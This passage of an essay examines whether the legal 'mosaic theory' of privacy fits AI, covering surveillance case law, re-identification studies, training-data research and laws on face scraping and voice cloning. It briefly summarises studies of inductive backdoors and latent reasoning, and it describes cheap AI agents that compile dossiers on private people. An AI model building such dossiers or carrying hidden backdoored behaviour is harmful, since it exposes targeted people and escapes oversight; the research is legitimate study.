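The judges who favoured the theory applied different tests. Ginsburg asked what a stranger could have observed, Alito asked what people expect the police to do, and Sotomayor asked whether the government could learn about private lives "more or less at will". Kerr doubts that Alito's test can work, because most people know little about real investigations and may get their ideas from television dramas. It is also unclear whether a mosaic exists as soon as police collect the data or only after they combine and analyse it. Kerr expects the technology to be obsolete by the time courts answer such questions.

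Defenders of the theory had little reply at first. Kerr complains that one group of scholars dismissed the puzzles by saying that solving them "is why we have judges".

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, proposed specific time limits in a model statute. Police who watched a particular person in public for more than 48 hours in total would need probable cause, the usual standard for a warrant. For between 20 minutes and 48 hours they would need reasonable suspicion, which is easier to show, and for less than 20 minutes only a legitimate policing purpose. These limits are arbitrary, but legislatures routinely set arbitrary limits, such as speed limits. Kerr points out that Slobogin's limits are statutory and that even Slobogin does not say how judges should apply the theory to the Constitution. This is a good argument against having judges set the limits, but it does not apply to legislatures.

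The computer scientist Steven Bellovin and three colleagues asked whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point a mosaic forms, in a paper he introduced in his blog post *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014). They drew on experiments in which software inferred facts about people from their phone data. Its accuracy at identifying someone's partner rose sharply after five days of data. Its accuracy on ethnicity hardly changed for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after 28 weeks. They proposed that police should need a warrant to collect enough data for predictions above a chosen level of accuracy.

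These jumps support the claim that accumulation matters, but they do not establish a single cutoff. The threshold for finding a partner was different from the one for ethnicity, and someone still has to decide how much accuracy is too much. Thresholds also fall as software improves, which is why Bellovin and colleagues wanted the law to allow for future algorithms. A limit based on 2014 software would now be far too permissive.

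Kerr would rather have courts decide that a technique is always a search or never one. His model is *Katz*, in which the Supreme Court brought telephone eavesdropping under the Fourth Amendment without asking how many calls the police had heard. This approach is much easier to apply, but it suits surveillance of private places better than surveillance of public ones. Few people think an officer should need a warrant to notice a passing car, but many would object if the police recorded every car's movements for years. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls Kerr's objections "quite forceful" but concludes that some shift towards a mosaic view will be necessary. High costs once kept the police from watching everyone, and technology has removed much of that protection.

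### Claims that nobody can disprove

Pozen's 2005 critique concerns the secrecy cases, in which agencies did not have to say who held the other pieces. A judge then has nothing to test, so almost any scrap of information qualifies for secrecy. Pozen called the more speculative claims unfalsifiable. The same reasoning can be used to detain people. The scholar Monica Eppinger has noted that interrogators collecting fragments could indefinitely hold someone who is not suspected of anything, since the detainee may not know which fragment would be useful.

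Pozen thinks the theory is essentially valid and wants judges to examine such claims more closely. One way to do this is to require an explanation of what the pieces are, who could obtain them, what that person could infer, and what damage would follow. A 2009 American executive order on classified information already requires part of this. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, but they don't have to show that an adversary could obtain the items.

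The path from a seemingly harmless detail to a sensitive one is easier to test when the claim concerns a private individual. A woman who wants a website to remove a page could show that an AI agent finds her home address only when it has access to that page. In *Sims*, the CIA withheld the names of universities without having to show anything comparable.

A failed test proves less than a successful one, because a better model or a newly published page could complete the path later. Requiring a path therefore screens out speculation but misses some real dangers. This is tolerable for removal requests, which people can make again when circumstances change, but riskier for datasets a government publishes, because the government cannot recall the copies.

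### How often has it hurt anyone?

Another objection is that combining data has rarely been shown to harm anyone. In 2011 Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed published attempts to re-identify people in datasets, mainly to assess the risk to health records. They found 14. On average the attackers identified about 26% of the records, but most of the studies were small, and only two used data that had been de-identified to existing standards. One of those two involved health records, and its success rate was 0.013%, or about two people in 15,000.

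Jane Yakowitz, a legal scholar who now publishes as Jane Bambauer, argued the same year in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* that the risks of anonymised data rarely, if ever, materialise. Researchers had shown that re-identification was possible, but she saw little evidence that anyone was doing it maliciously.

These reviews are limited evidence about person-targeted capabilities. They covered datasets without names, not ordinary web pages about named people, and cases that victims never traced to their source would have gone unreported. In one well-documented case from 2021, an American Catholic newsletter matched data from a dating app to places where a senior priest lived and worked, and he resigned. The data was for sale, so it was not public in the sense of being open to everyone.

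The 2026 experiments show that re-identification has become more feasible. Most of the attacks that El Emam and colleagues reviewed required expertise, but agents like those built by Lermen, Chen and their colleagues now do such work for a few dollars a person. If re-identification was rare in 2011 partly because it was difficult, its rarity then is no longer a reason for reassurance.

The experiments provide much less evidence of harm, because the volunteers' reactions to their dossiers show only what they feared. Even the home addresses that Grok gave out are doubtful evidence for the mosaic theory, since a data broker already listed at least some of them in full. It is reasonable to expect more harm as the cost falls, but nobody has measured how much of that harm comes from combining pieces of information that are harmless on their own.

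### Whether a conclusion is speech

A law against combining public facts may also restrict what people can think and say. Eugene Volokh, an American scholar of free speech, argued in 2000 that a right to control information about oneself is largely a right to stop other people from speaking. *Is Data Speech?* (Bambauer, 2014) goes further, arguing that lawmakers worry about data because of what people might learn from it, and that privacy laws therefore regulate minds rather than technology. A reporter who compares a senator's travel records with a list of donors' homes is assembling a mosaic, and most people would want the reporter to be free to do it.

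The free-speech objection applies to rules for private people and companies, not to using the theory under the Fourth Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records about doctors' prescribing and the use of those records to market drugs. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, but it objected mainly that Vermont had singled out one group of speakers and one purpose. It said that a law allowing disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances would be a different case.

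The legal scholar Neil Richards replies that most data-protection rules govern how businesses handle information and don't restrict public debate. Courts have sometimes agreed, as in 2001, when a federal appeals court upheld a ban on a credit bureau selling marketing lists drawn from people's credit files. The court reasoned that such lists concern private matters and deserve less protection than public debate.

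Clearview AI relied on the free-speech argument when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued it in Illinois for measuring people's faces without their consent. Clearview said the First Amendment protected its analysis of public photographs. In 2021 a state judge agreed that the First Amendment gave this work some protection, but let the case go ahead because the state's interest in requiring consent was strong enough. A federal judge in Chicago reached a similar conclusion the next year. Both rulings came at an early stage, and Clearview settled with the ACLU in 2022, agreeing to stop offering its face database to most private businesses in the United States.

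The Clearview rulings give the mosaic theory only limited support. A company can measure a face from a single photograph, so the judges did not need to consider what several pieces of information reveal together. A law against working out where somebody lives from a series of café pictures would be harder to defend, since the forbidden act is close to ordinary reasoning. Legislators could more easily defend restrictions on what people do with the conclusion, such as publishing an address to threaten someone.

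### Amount or flow

A different criticism, based on contextual integrity, is that the mosaic theory misdescribes what is wrong. Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She observes that settings such as medicine, school and friendship each have norms about information. She describes a flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or for sale. Changing any one of these can break a norm. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

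A practice that breaks a norm may still be justified, because some norms are bad and some new practices are improvements. Nissenbaum then asks whose interests the new flow of information benefits, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting. A hospital that begins sharing records with researchers might pass this test even though patients did not expect the sharing.

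The two approaches often give different verdicts.

| Case | Judged by amount | Judged by flow |
|---|---|---|
| A family doctor keeps 30 years of notes on a patient | A very revealing mosaic | Acceptable while the notes are used for the patient's care |
| A school sells one pupil's harmless essay to an advertiser | One harmless piece, so no mosaic | Wrong, because pupils write for their teachers |
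| A biographer collects everything a president did in public | A mosaic | Acceptable, because the public is expected to scrutinise presidents |
| A stranger's AI agent compiles a file from a woman's hobby posts and her relatives' photographs | Harmful if the file reveals much more than the posts do | Probably wrong, because the information has reached a new audience for a new purpose |

In the first three cases, contextual integrity seems closer to what most people would say. It also fits Monteiro and colleagues' finding that people's comfort with an inference depends on who uses it.

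The fourth case is harder because the people Chen and colleagues surveyed disagreed widely about whether such profiling invades privacy. If there is no settled norm, contextual integrity doesn't provide a clear answer, and Kerr's complaint about the lack of clear lines applies to it too.

A defender of the mosaic theory can also reply that nobody can judge a flow of information without knowing what the recipient can infer from it. Someone who receives a year of a person's café pictures may be able to work out that person's home address. Nissenbaum has long treated the compiling of public records as a threat to privacy, partly because it moves information out of the settings where people disclosed it. Her theory therefore needs the mosaic theory's factual claim that combinations reveal more than their parts, but it does not need a rule based on the amount of information.

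### Whether *Chatrie* makes the theory unnecessary

Kagan's opinion for the Supreme Court supports the suggestion by Stevens & Lee that *Chatrie* may end the mosaic theory in practice. She noted that the police in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation, and in a footnote she asked questions much like Kerr's about the government's proposed "grace period" for location data. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for data from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 to 6:30? Would separate state and federal investigations each get an allowance? She was criticising the government's proposal, but the questions are just as awkward for anyone who wants courts to count hours to protect privacy.

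Kagan treats a step as a search every time, which is the method Kerr recommended in 2012. But Kerr had supported the government in the case. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion surprising and said people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

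The Court stopped measuring how long tracking lasted but still worried about how much information it accumulated. Gorsuch asked why an hour or two of digital tracking invades someone's privacy when an officer could follow the same person for that long without it counting as a search. Kagan's answer depends largely on the reach of Google's database. The legal scholars David Gray and Danielle Citron had proposed something similar in 2013. Their article *A Shattered Looking Glass* examines the idea that people can expect privacy in a quantity of information without expecting it in each part. In related work, they suggested that courts ask whether a technology makes broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible, rather than how long the police used it on one suspect.

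In a Dorf on Law post, Tokson agrees that duration should not matter when police can search a record of everyone's past, but he thinks the Court went too far in suggesting that it never matters. An officer may photograph a house from the pavement without a warrant. If the amount of surveillance is irrelevant, police could also film the house for a year with a camera hidden on a utility pole. Abandoning the mosaic theory would then give people less protection in public places, even though it would give their phone data more.

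Cameras that read number plates are likely to be the next test of the mosaic theory. Norfolk, Virginia, has nearly 200 of them, and two residents sued after the cameras recorded their cars hundreds of times. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), decided five months before *Chatrie*, a federal judge ruled for the city because the residents had not shown that the system could track the whole of a person's movements. The judge noted that courts have almost always held that police do not conduct a search when they photograph plates on public roads or look through a database of the pictures. The judge also noted that several federal judges, including one on the same court, have recently disagreed.

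The residents have appealed. According to The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target after Supreme Court reins in location tracking*, some legal scholars think *Chatrie* could affect such systems. The residents can now argue that Norfolk's database, like Google's, lets police look into anyone's past movements. But its pictures show cars on public roads, where the Court has said drivers can't expect privacy, so the residents will probably still need to argue that the pictures deserve protection as a collection.

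*Chatrie* gives even less protection to information scattered across public web pages. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the ruling will cover location data held by other apps, and says it may also affect warrants for the names of people who searched for particular words. Companies hold those records privately. Kagan stressed that Location History tracked people into homes and clinics, that users treated it as their own journal, and that they had not shared it with Google in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see it. None of this is true of a picture posted on an open account.

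If a police officer had an AI agent read 400 public pages and work out a woman's daily routine, her lawyer would have little to rely on except the mosaic theory. Kerr's alternative offers no good answer here, because it would have to treat reading a public page as either always a search or never one. The first rule would require an officer to get a warrant to read the news, and the second would let the police run the agent on anyone they liked.

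## Does the mosaic argument apply to training a model?

When an AI agent compiles a file on a woman, the file is a mosaic in the usual sense because every page it draws on is about her. Training is less obviously like this, since a speech model can copy the voice of someone who was not in its training data. In both cases, harmless pieces can be harmful together, but this justifies limits on training data only if that data contributes to the harm in the same way as the pieces of a mosaic.

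Three questions help separate the cases. Do the harmless pieces concern the person the system targets? If a developer removed that person's pieces, could the system still target that person? Does the harm arise when a developer trains the model or when somebody uses it? The answers are easy for the GPS positions in *Maynard*. The positions all concerned one driver, the police would have had no record of his movements that month without them, and in the court's view the intrusion came from collecting them.

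### Five capabilities compared

| Capability | Do the pieces concern the target? | Would removing them from training remove the ability? | When does the harm arise? | Fit with a mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a voice from a clip | No, they come from other speakers | No | At use | Poor |
| Depicting someone from supplied photographs | Only the supplied photographs do | No, unless the photographs themselves go | When someone makes the pictures, or a model for making them | Poor |
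| Depicting a memorised public figure from a name | Yes | Mostly | Mainly at use | Partial |
| Recognising an author from a new text | Yes | Probably | At use, though training does the combining | Good |
| Compiling a file with an agent | Yes, but the agent finds them at run time | No, but taking down the web pages might | At use | Good, but not as an account of training |

The mosaic argument fits voice cloning worst. When Kim and colleagues retrained Voicebox without the recordings of ten readers, the similarity scores of those readers' voice clones fell by only 0.021. Two strangers score about 0.09 on the same scale, so the readers' own recordings accounted for roughly 3% of the distance between a stranger's voice and the clone. Almost any few hundred speakers would do for training, and their recordings aren't pieces of information about the person being cloned. The only piece about that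 person is the clip the model is given to copy, which can't form a mosaic by itself.

A defender of the mosaic theory could widen it to say that many people's recordings together endanger someone else. This is true, but the theory then becomes a claim about a dangerous tool. The question is whether anyone should build or release that tool, and whose recordings went into it makes little difference.

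Harmless training data can endanger people's privacy in other ways, even if it contains nothing about them. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning language models on innocuous material, such as customer-support conversations or code that prints its internal variables, made them share personal information inappropriately. The training data contained no privacy violations for a filter to catch. The fine-tuning had changed how the models handled information about people, so the mosaic argument does not fit this case either.

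The mosaic argument applies only partly to public figures whom a model has memorised. An image generator could not produce an actor's face from the name without captioned photographs of that actor. But each photograph already shows the face. The model needs hundreds of them because it learns slowly, and together they reveal little that a single picture does not.

Author recognition is closer to a true mosaic, because a writer's habits and interests emerge only across many texts. A scientist's published papers are harmless, yet a model that has learned from them can identify the scientist as the writer of an anonymous review. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named reviewers far more often when it rated them as familiar, as one would expect if the ability depended on the author's own writing. But this compares different people, so retraining a model without some authors' writing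 would be a better test. Even if an author's papers were left out of training, someone could supply them at run time.

Profiling agents fit the mosaic theory well, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the danger of scattered data in similar terms. But Chen and colleagues' agent compiled almost all of its facts from the web, and training supplied only the skill to combine them.

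### A mosaic inside the training data

A model that recognizes an author may be combining clues, or it may just have memorized a distinctive one. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *Connecting the Dots*. They scattered clues across separate training documents, none of which gave the answer, and checked whether the trained model could state it. They wanted to know whether a model could still learn a dangerous fact that had been deleted from its training data if hints about it remained.

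The researchers replaced the names of five well-known cities, including Paris and Tokyo, with meaningless ones such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One such distance leaves many possible locations, since a place 16,900 kilometres from Sydney could be anywhere on a circle about 18,800 kilometres round. Distances from three known cities normally fix a single point, but no document contained three.

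The models named the mystery city correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. A model that had learned which five cities were involved, but not which was which, would score 20%. The models could also use the answer. When given a local food and foods from neighbouring countries to choose from, they assigned the local food an average probability of 57%. They did both without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, still without written reasoning.

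A model can therefore assemble a mosaic in its weights, but not reliably. In another task, the models had to work out simple mathematical functions from examples, and they struggled with the more complicated ones. When the examples came from two unnamed functions at once, the models did better than chance but still poorly. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much harder reasoning that real dangers would involve. The training sets in their experiments contained almost nothing but clues, while a scrape of the web mixes any clues with irrelevant pages.

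Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without any of that reasoning appearing in the text the model is working on.

The ability may depend on what the model already knows. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city test on an open model, Gemma 3 12B. The model mostly failed when they fine-tuned every layer with LoRA, but had some success when they changed only one middle layer. In several tasks, fine-tuning did little more than add one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity. They suggest that this pushes the model towards a concept it already has.

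If that explanation is right, the scattered distances linked a new name to the model's already detailed concept of Paris, rather than teaching it about an unknown place. A person does something similar when they work out which celebrity is using a pseudonym. If the model had no information about a private citizen, it would have no existing concept of that person to link to a new name.

The closest follow-up study about a real person has the same limitation, because few people are better documented than its subject, Adolf Hitler. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless biographical details that fitted Hitler but did not individually identify him, and the model began to answer as Hitler. Other follow-up studies concern the model's own traits. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and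 Barsheshat found that 200 dry, politically slanted answers about economics shifted a model's views on unrelated subjects.

### When the facts are about people

If one web page names a woman's husband and another gives his birthplace, a model trained on both may or may not be able to say where her husband was born. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented people, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They added worked examples that combined the two facts for 450 of the couples, and tested the models on another 243.

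The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to name the spouse's birthplace immediately. Two interventions in the model's internal workings also failed to help. The models could often answer when allowed to reason step by step in writing, and Llama 3 8B had some success without written reasoning if both facts had appeared in the same training document.

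Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who had created that language, a fact the model had learned in its original training. Without writing out its reasoning, the model answered such questions correctly about 20% of the time. A model can therefore combine a new fact about an obscure person with a well-known fact more easily than with another obscure fact.

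Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) asked models questions such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year given by a chemical element's atomic number. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%, although Greenblatt could not completely rule out hidden reasoning by Gemini. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Many of the questions were about famous people, and Greenblatt left out the birthdays of Miss America winners because models had not reliably memorised them. Most private citizens would certainly be too obscure for the test as well.

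How well models link facts also depends on the kind of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models linked facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and found that the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps.

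These limits protect people less than they seem to, because current models routinely write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written down two facts it recalls about a woman, it can combine them as easily as if they had been in the prompt. The main protection is that the model probably hasn't memorised the facts. Staufer notes that models tend to conflate rarely mentioned people, and may invent details about them when the context gives few clues.

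When a model silently combines facts during training, the result can also be false. Experiments on five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* suggest that one mechanism, associating concepts that occur together, produces both correct deductions and invented facts. A model could therefore combine facts about a real person into a false conclusion that appears on no page the person could correct.

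None of these experiments used real facts about private people scattered through an ordinary web scrape. Their results suggest that a model could plausibly combine such facts into a mosaic for people it has already learned a lot about, but is unlikely to do so for most others.

### If only the cost has changed

A rival account says that AI has changed how much effort it takes to learn things about people, but not what anyone could learn in principle. A patient stranger could have worked out the commute of Chen and colleagues' volunteer from the same café pictures. Chen and colleagues say one of the root causes of the problem is the ability to match fragments from different platforms and periods to one person "at low cost". The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the FBI's rap sheets in *Reporters Committee*.

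Price matters because it determines who is worth targeting. A fraudster who cares only about money will compile a file if

$$p\,g>c$$

where *p* is the chance that the file leads to a successful fraud, *g* is the gain and *c* is the cost of the file. Suppose one file in 100 leads to a fraud worth $1,000. Each file is then worth $10 to the fraudster. If an investigator charges $200, only rich victims are worth the trouble. At the $3 that the Zhejiang agent cost, almost anyone is.

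The cost argument applies to more of the entries in the table than the mosaic theory does. Impressionists could imitate voices, and photo editors could put a woman's face on another body, long before a model could do either in seconds. Neither task involves inferring a hidden fact from a collection of clues, but both have clearly become cheaper.

The mosaic argument is less convincing for author recognition. No human reader has read enough to identify who wrote thousands of anonymous reviews from memory, and a team large enough to try would cost more than almost anyone could pay. A difference in cost can be so large that it amounts to a new ability. The profiling trial doesn't settle the question, because the doctoral students stopped after an average of 18 minutes. A fairer test would be to pay investigators to keep going for days and see whether they found everything the agent had found.

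The two accounts lead to different rules. If the problem is what the pages reveal in combination, the law should consider the collection as a whole, and a woman could ask a website to remove a page that is harmless on its own because of what it adds to others. If the problem is how easily the pages can be gathered, they can stay up as long as gathering them remains slow or expensive. Websites could limit bulk downloads, and AI companies could refuse to compile files on private individuals.

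The accounts also differ on how much a partial remedy helps. Chen and colleagues note that web archives and mirror sites often keep copies of pages that someone has taken down. If one copy survives, the mosaic is still complete. Under the cost argument, removal helps whenever the surviving copy is harder to find. But this protection weakens as agents get cheaper, and such measures slow down journalists as well as stalkers.

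Neither account gives much reason to remove people's recordings from the training data of speech models. Removing enough of them to make cloning difficult would probably make the model much worse at reading text aloud. Checks on who may clone whose voice are a more direct way to make misuse harder.

### Regulating what a model can infer

Some writers have tried to bring mosaic reasoning into AI law. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, LaFever argued in *Beyond GDPR* that a system's risk level should depend partly on technical protection against the "Mosaic Effect", in which people are re-identified by combining datasets that are anonymous separately. LaFever is co-chief executive of Anonos, which sells data-protection technology and stood to gain from such a rule. The proposal suits cases like the hospital records Sweeney re-identified, but it would not address a cloned voice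 or a file on someone whose name the user already knows.

In the essay *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026), a Harvard undergraduate, argues that the law should govern what models can infer as well as the data they hold. Ogbogu argues that rights to see, correct and delete records cannot be applied to an ability spread across a model's weights, and proposes extending privacy law to inferred facts. Companies that deploy models at scale would have to test whether the models can infer traits such as health, income or politics from ordinary use, and publish impact assessments for independent reviewers to check.

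Ogbogu's diagnosis fits general skills well, since deleting one person's data barely affects those skills. It is less clear what to do about a bad audit result. GPT-4 placed the Reddit commuter in Melbourne because it knew where drivers make hook turns, and a model without that knowledge would be worse at answering harmless questions about traffic rules. An audit is therefore more useful for deciding what a finished product may do, such as whether it should guess a stranger's health from their posts, than for deciding what a model may know.

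Rules about inferred facts are also hard to apply when the data came from other people. In an opinion article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey imagines that Alice shares data from a health tracker and a model infers a raised cancer risk in her postcode. Her neighbour Bob may then face closer scrutiny from an insurer, though he never dealt with the company and it doesn't know who he is. He gets no notice and has no record to delete. Dickey concludes that privacy needs to be partly a collective right. People whose voices a model can clone are in a similar position to Bob, except that the user who supplies the clip usually knows whose voice it is.

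### What a threshold would have to measure

A rule that applied only above some level of capability would need a way to measure capability. Training set size is a poor measure, because a model can learn to clone voices from a fairly small training set. The rule should instead rely on tests of what a system can do to people, including people who are not famous.

To measure memorised facts about a person, testers can turn off web search and count the facts the model still produces. They have to adjust the count for what a model can guess from the person's name alone. Staufer proposes treating a link between a person, a property and a value as personal data in a model if someone could recover it by means reasonably likely to be used.

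For combinations, the measure should isolate what the pieces reveal only together. *GraphProfiler* (2026) includes a test of whether a small set of someone's texts is enough to infer one trait, and lets the model answer that it is not. Testers could adapt this by also showing the model each text separately:

$$M=s(t_1,\dots,t_n)-\max_i\,s(t_i)$$

Here *s* is the share of people whose trait the model infers correctly from the texts it receives, and *t*₁ to *tₙ* are the texts. The second term uses each person's most revealing text. If the model infers the home city correctly for 70% of people from ten posts together and for 65% from the best single post, *M* is only 5 percentage points. Most of the exposure then comes from single posts that were not harmless on their own, so the mosaic theory explains little of it.

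A regulator persuaded by the cost argument would measure the cost of each correct identification, and would also need to count the wrong ones. The agent built by Lermen and colleagues cost $1 to $4 per attempt and correctly named 67% of its targets, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6.

Suitable test data is hard to get. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) explains that testers need to know people's private traits to score the guesses, and that privacy law and consent rules make such records hard to collect and share. Testers can use invented people instead. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) offers 100,000, with households, relationships and histories, though its developers do not present it as a perfect model of a population. People invented by a language model may conform to stereotypes, which would make a system that guesses from stereotypes look more accurate than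 it would be on real people. Tests on invented people also cannot show what a model has memorised about real ones, so some tests will still need volunteers.

Testers must examine the whole product as well as the model inside it. Whether Gemini refused to profile the scientists depended on the system it ran in, so the same weights could cross a threshold in one product and not in another. Even with a good measure, Kerr's problem of where to draw the line would remain.

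## Which laws already single out these capabilities?

Legislators have mostly regulated particular acts, such as collecting faces, distributing a tool for copying someone or publishing a fake, rather than setting thresholds for what a model can do. By December 2026, rules aimed at a person's likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice) covered each of these acts, though many of the rules are narrow. Far fewer rules were written to address AI-made files about people or the unmasking of anonymous authors.

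### Collecting faces

The strictest rule on gathering data is in the EU's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security-camera footage. In guidelines that year, the European Commission defined a database as any collection organised for quick computer search, even if face recognition is not its only purpose. Scraping can be untargeted even if the bots obey robots.txt, and posting one's own picture on social media does not count as agreeing to be in such a database.

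The ban does not cover most of the data behind person-targeted capabilities. The Commission excludes voice samples and face collections that developers use only to train or test models, without identifying the people in them. It also excludes scraping faces to train generators that depict fictitious people, because such generators do not recognise anyone. The Commission did not discuss generators that can also depict real people, but the same reasoning would seem to exempt them. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, warns that this exclusion may not account for increasingly sophisticated deepfakes.

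The ban also doesn't cover targeted scraping, such as tools that collect pictures only of specific people or search the web for matches to a single photograph. The rule protects the public against mass surveillance, but it doesn't stop someone from gathering 20 photographs of one woman to fine-tune a model of her.

European regulators have fined Clearview AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for using personal data even if the data is public. The Future of Privacy Forum lists fines of €20 million each in Italy and France in 2022 and €30 million in the Netherlands in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, and the Dutch regulator complained that earlier fines had not changed its behaviour.

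Courts elsewhere have disagreed about how far such laws reach. In 2023, a British tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine against Clearview because its customers were foreign police forces and other government bodies. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. In Alberta, a judge ruled in 2025 that the province could regulate Clearview, but that the consent rule in its privacy law violated freedom of expression. The rule restricted the use of public web pages so broadly that it would have applied to ordinary search engines.

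The most powerful rule in the United States is a state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company needs a person's written consent before it collects a scan of their face geometry or a voiceprint. Photographs alone don't count, so the law applies when software measures the face. People can sue without showing further injury, for $1,000 per careless violation or $5,000 per deliberate one. A 2024 amendment stopped them from claiming separately for each repeated scan. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave people in a class action a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, because the company could not afford a large cash payment.

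### Training on public recordings

The GDPR has no special rule for voice models, but regulators have begun to explain how it applies to them. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, addresses when a model itself contains personal data. Under the opinion, a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice always contains personal data. Other models count as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could obtain the training subjects' personal data from them by means reasonably likely to be used.

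This test protects people whose data went into the model. A zero-shot voice model might pass it and still be able to copy anyone's voice from a short clip, whoever supplies it. The EDPB recognises that developers often design models to draw conclusions about people outside the training data, but that ability does not by itself make the weights personal data.

Private developers who scrape the web usually rely on a legal basis called legitimate interest. They must have a lawful and specific purpose, need the personal data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people whose data they use do not outweigh their own. In June 2025, France's regulator accepted that scraping for AI training could meet this test with suitable safeguards, including not scraping sites that object.

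The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the legitimate-interest test directly to voice cloning. In one example, an organisation collects many public voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator. If it takes no extra measures to protect the recordings or limit malicious use, it cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another example, a text model generally passes because its developer uses only freely accessible sources, limits memorisation and restricts problematic output.

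The voice example is unusual because it makes the lawfulness of training depend partly on what people might later do with the model. The EDPB also tells developers to consider deepfakes, profiling and the possible unmasking of anonymous writers when they weigh people's interests. But it does not specify which safeguards a voice developer needs, and its guidelines are still a draft, on which it took comments until 30 October 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that EU governments were also negotiating changes to the GDPR.

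### Products made to copy a person

Tennessee was the first American state to write a law to address AI voice cloning. Its *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, known as the ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It gives everyone, famous or not, a property right in their voice, including recognisable simulations of it.

Under the act, a person can also be sued for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness", if they know that the individual did not authorise this. A model fine-tuned to sing like one named star clearly fits. The thousands of celebrity image models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai would fit too, if the people who shared them knew that the celebrities had not agreed.

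A general voice cloner probably does not fit, because its developer doesn't know whose voice a customer will choose and so can hardly know that the person refused. Someone suing the developer could argue that each clone is of a particular person and that the product's purpose is to copy people. But the word "particular" would add very little if it covered anyone a user picked.

Several law firms have read the clause more broadly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes it as aimed at those responsible for any AI model or platform that lets users create audio tracks, and Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* describes it as aimed at developers of generative AI. Both quote a version that refers only to "an individual's" voice, while the enacted text has the narrower words "particular, identifiable". But Dickinson Wright correctly notes that the act does not define "primary purpose or function",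 so a court could still interpret that phrase in a way developers do not expect.

The proposed federal law is clearer. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced on 20 May, would give every individual a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would make a distributor liable if its product is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals", has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

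The bill also contains a safe harbour. A company that distributes a product outside those three categories would not be liable when customers use it to publish unauthorised replicas. This would protect a general-purpose cloning tool unless its developer advertised it as a way to copy a particular person, such as Taylor Swift. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, after replacing the introduced text with its own version. The bill was placed on the Senate's calendar on 24 June, the last action listed by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

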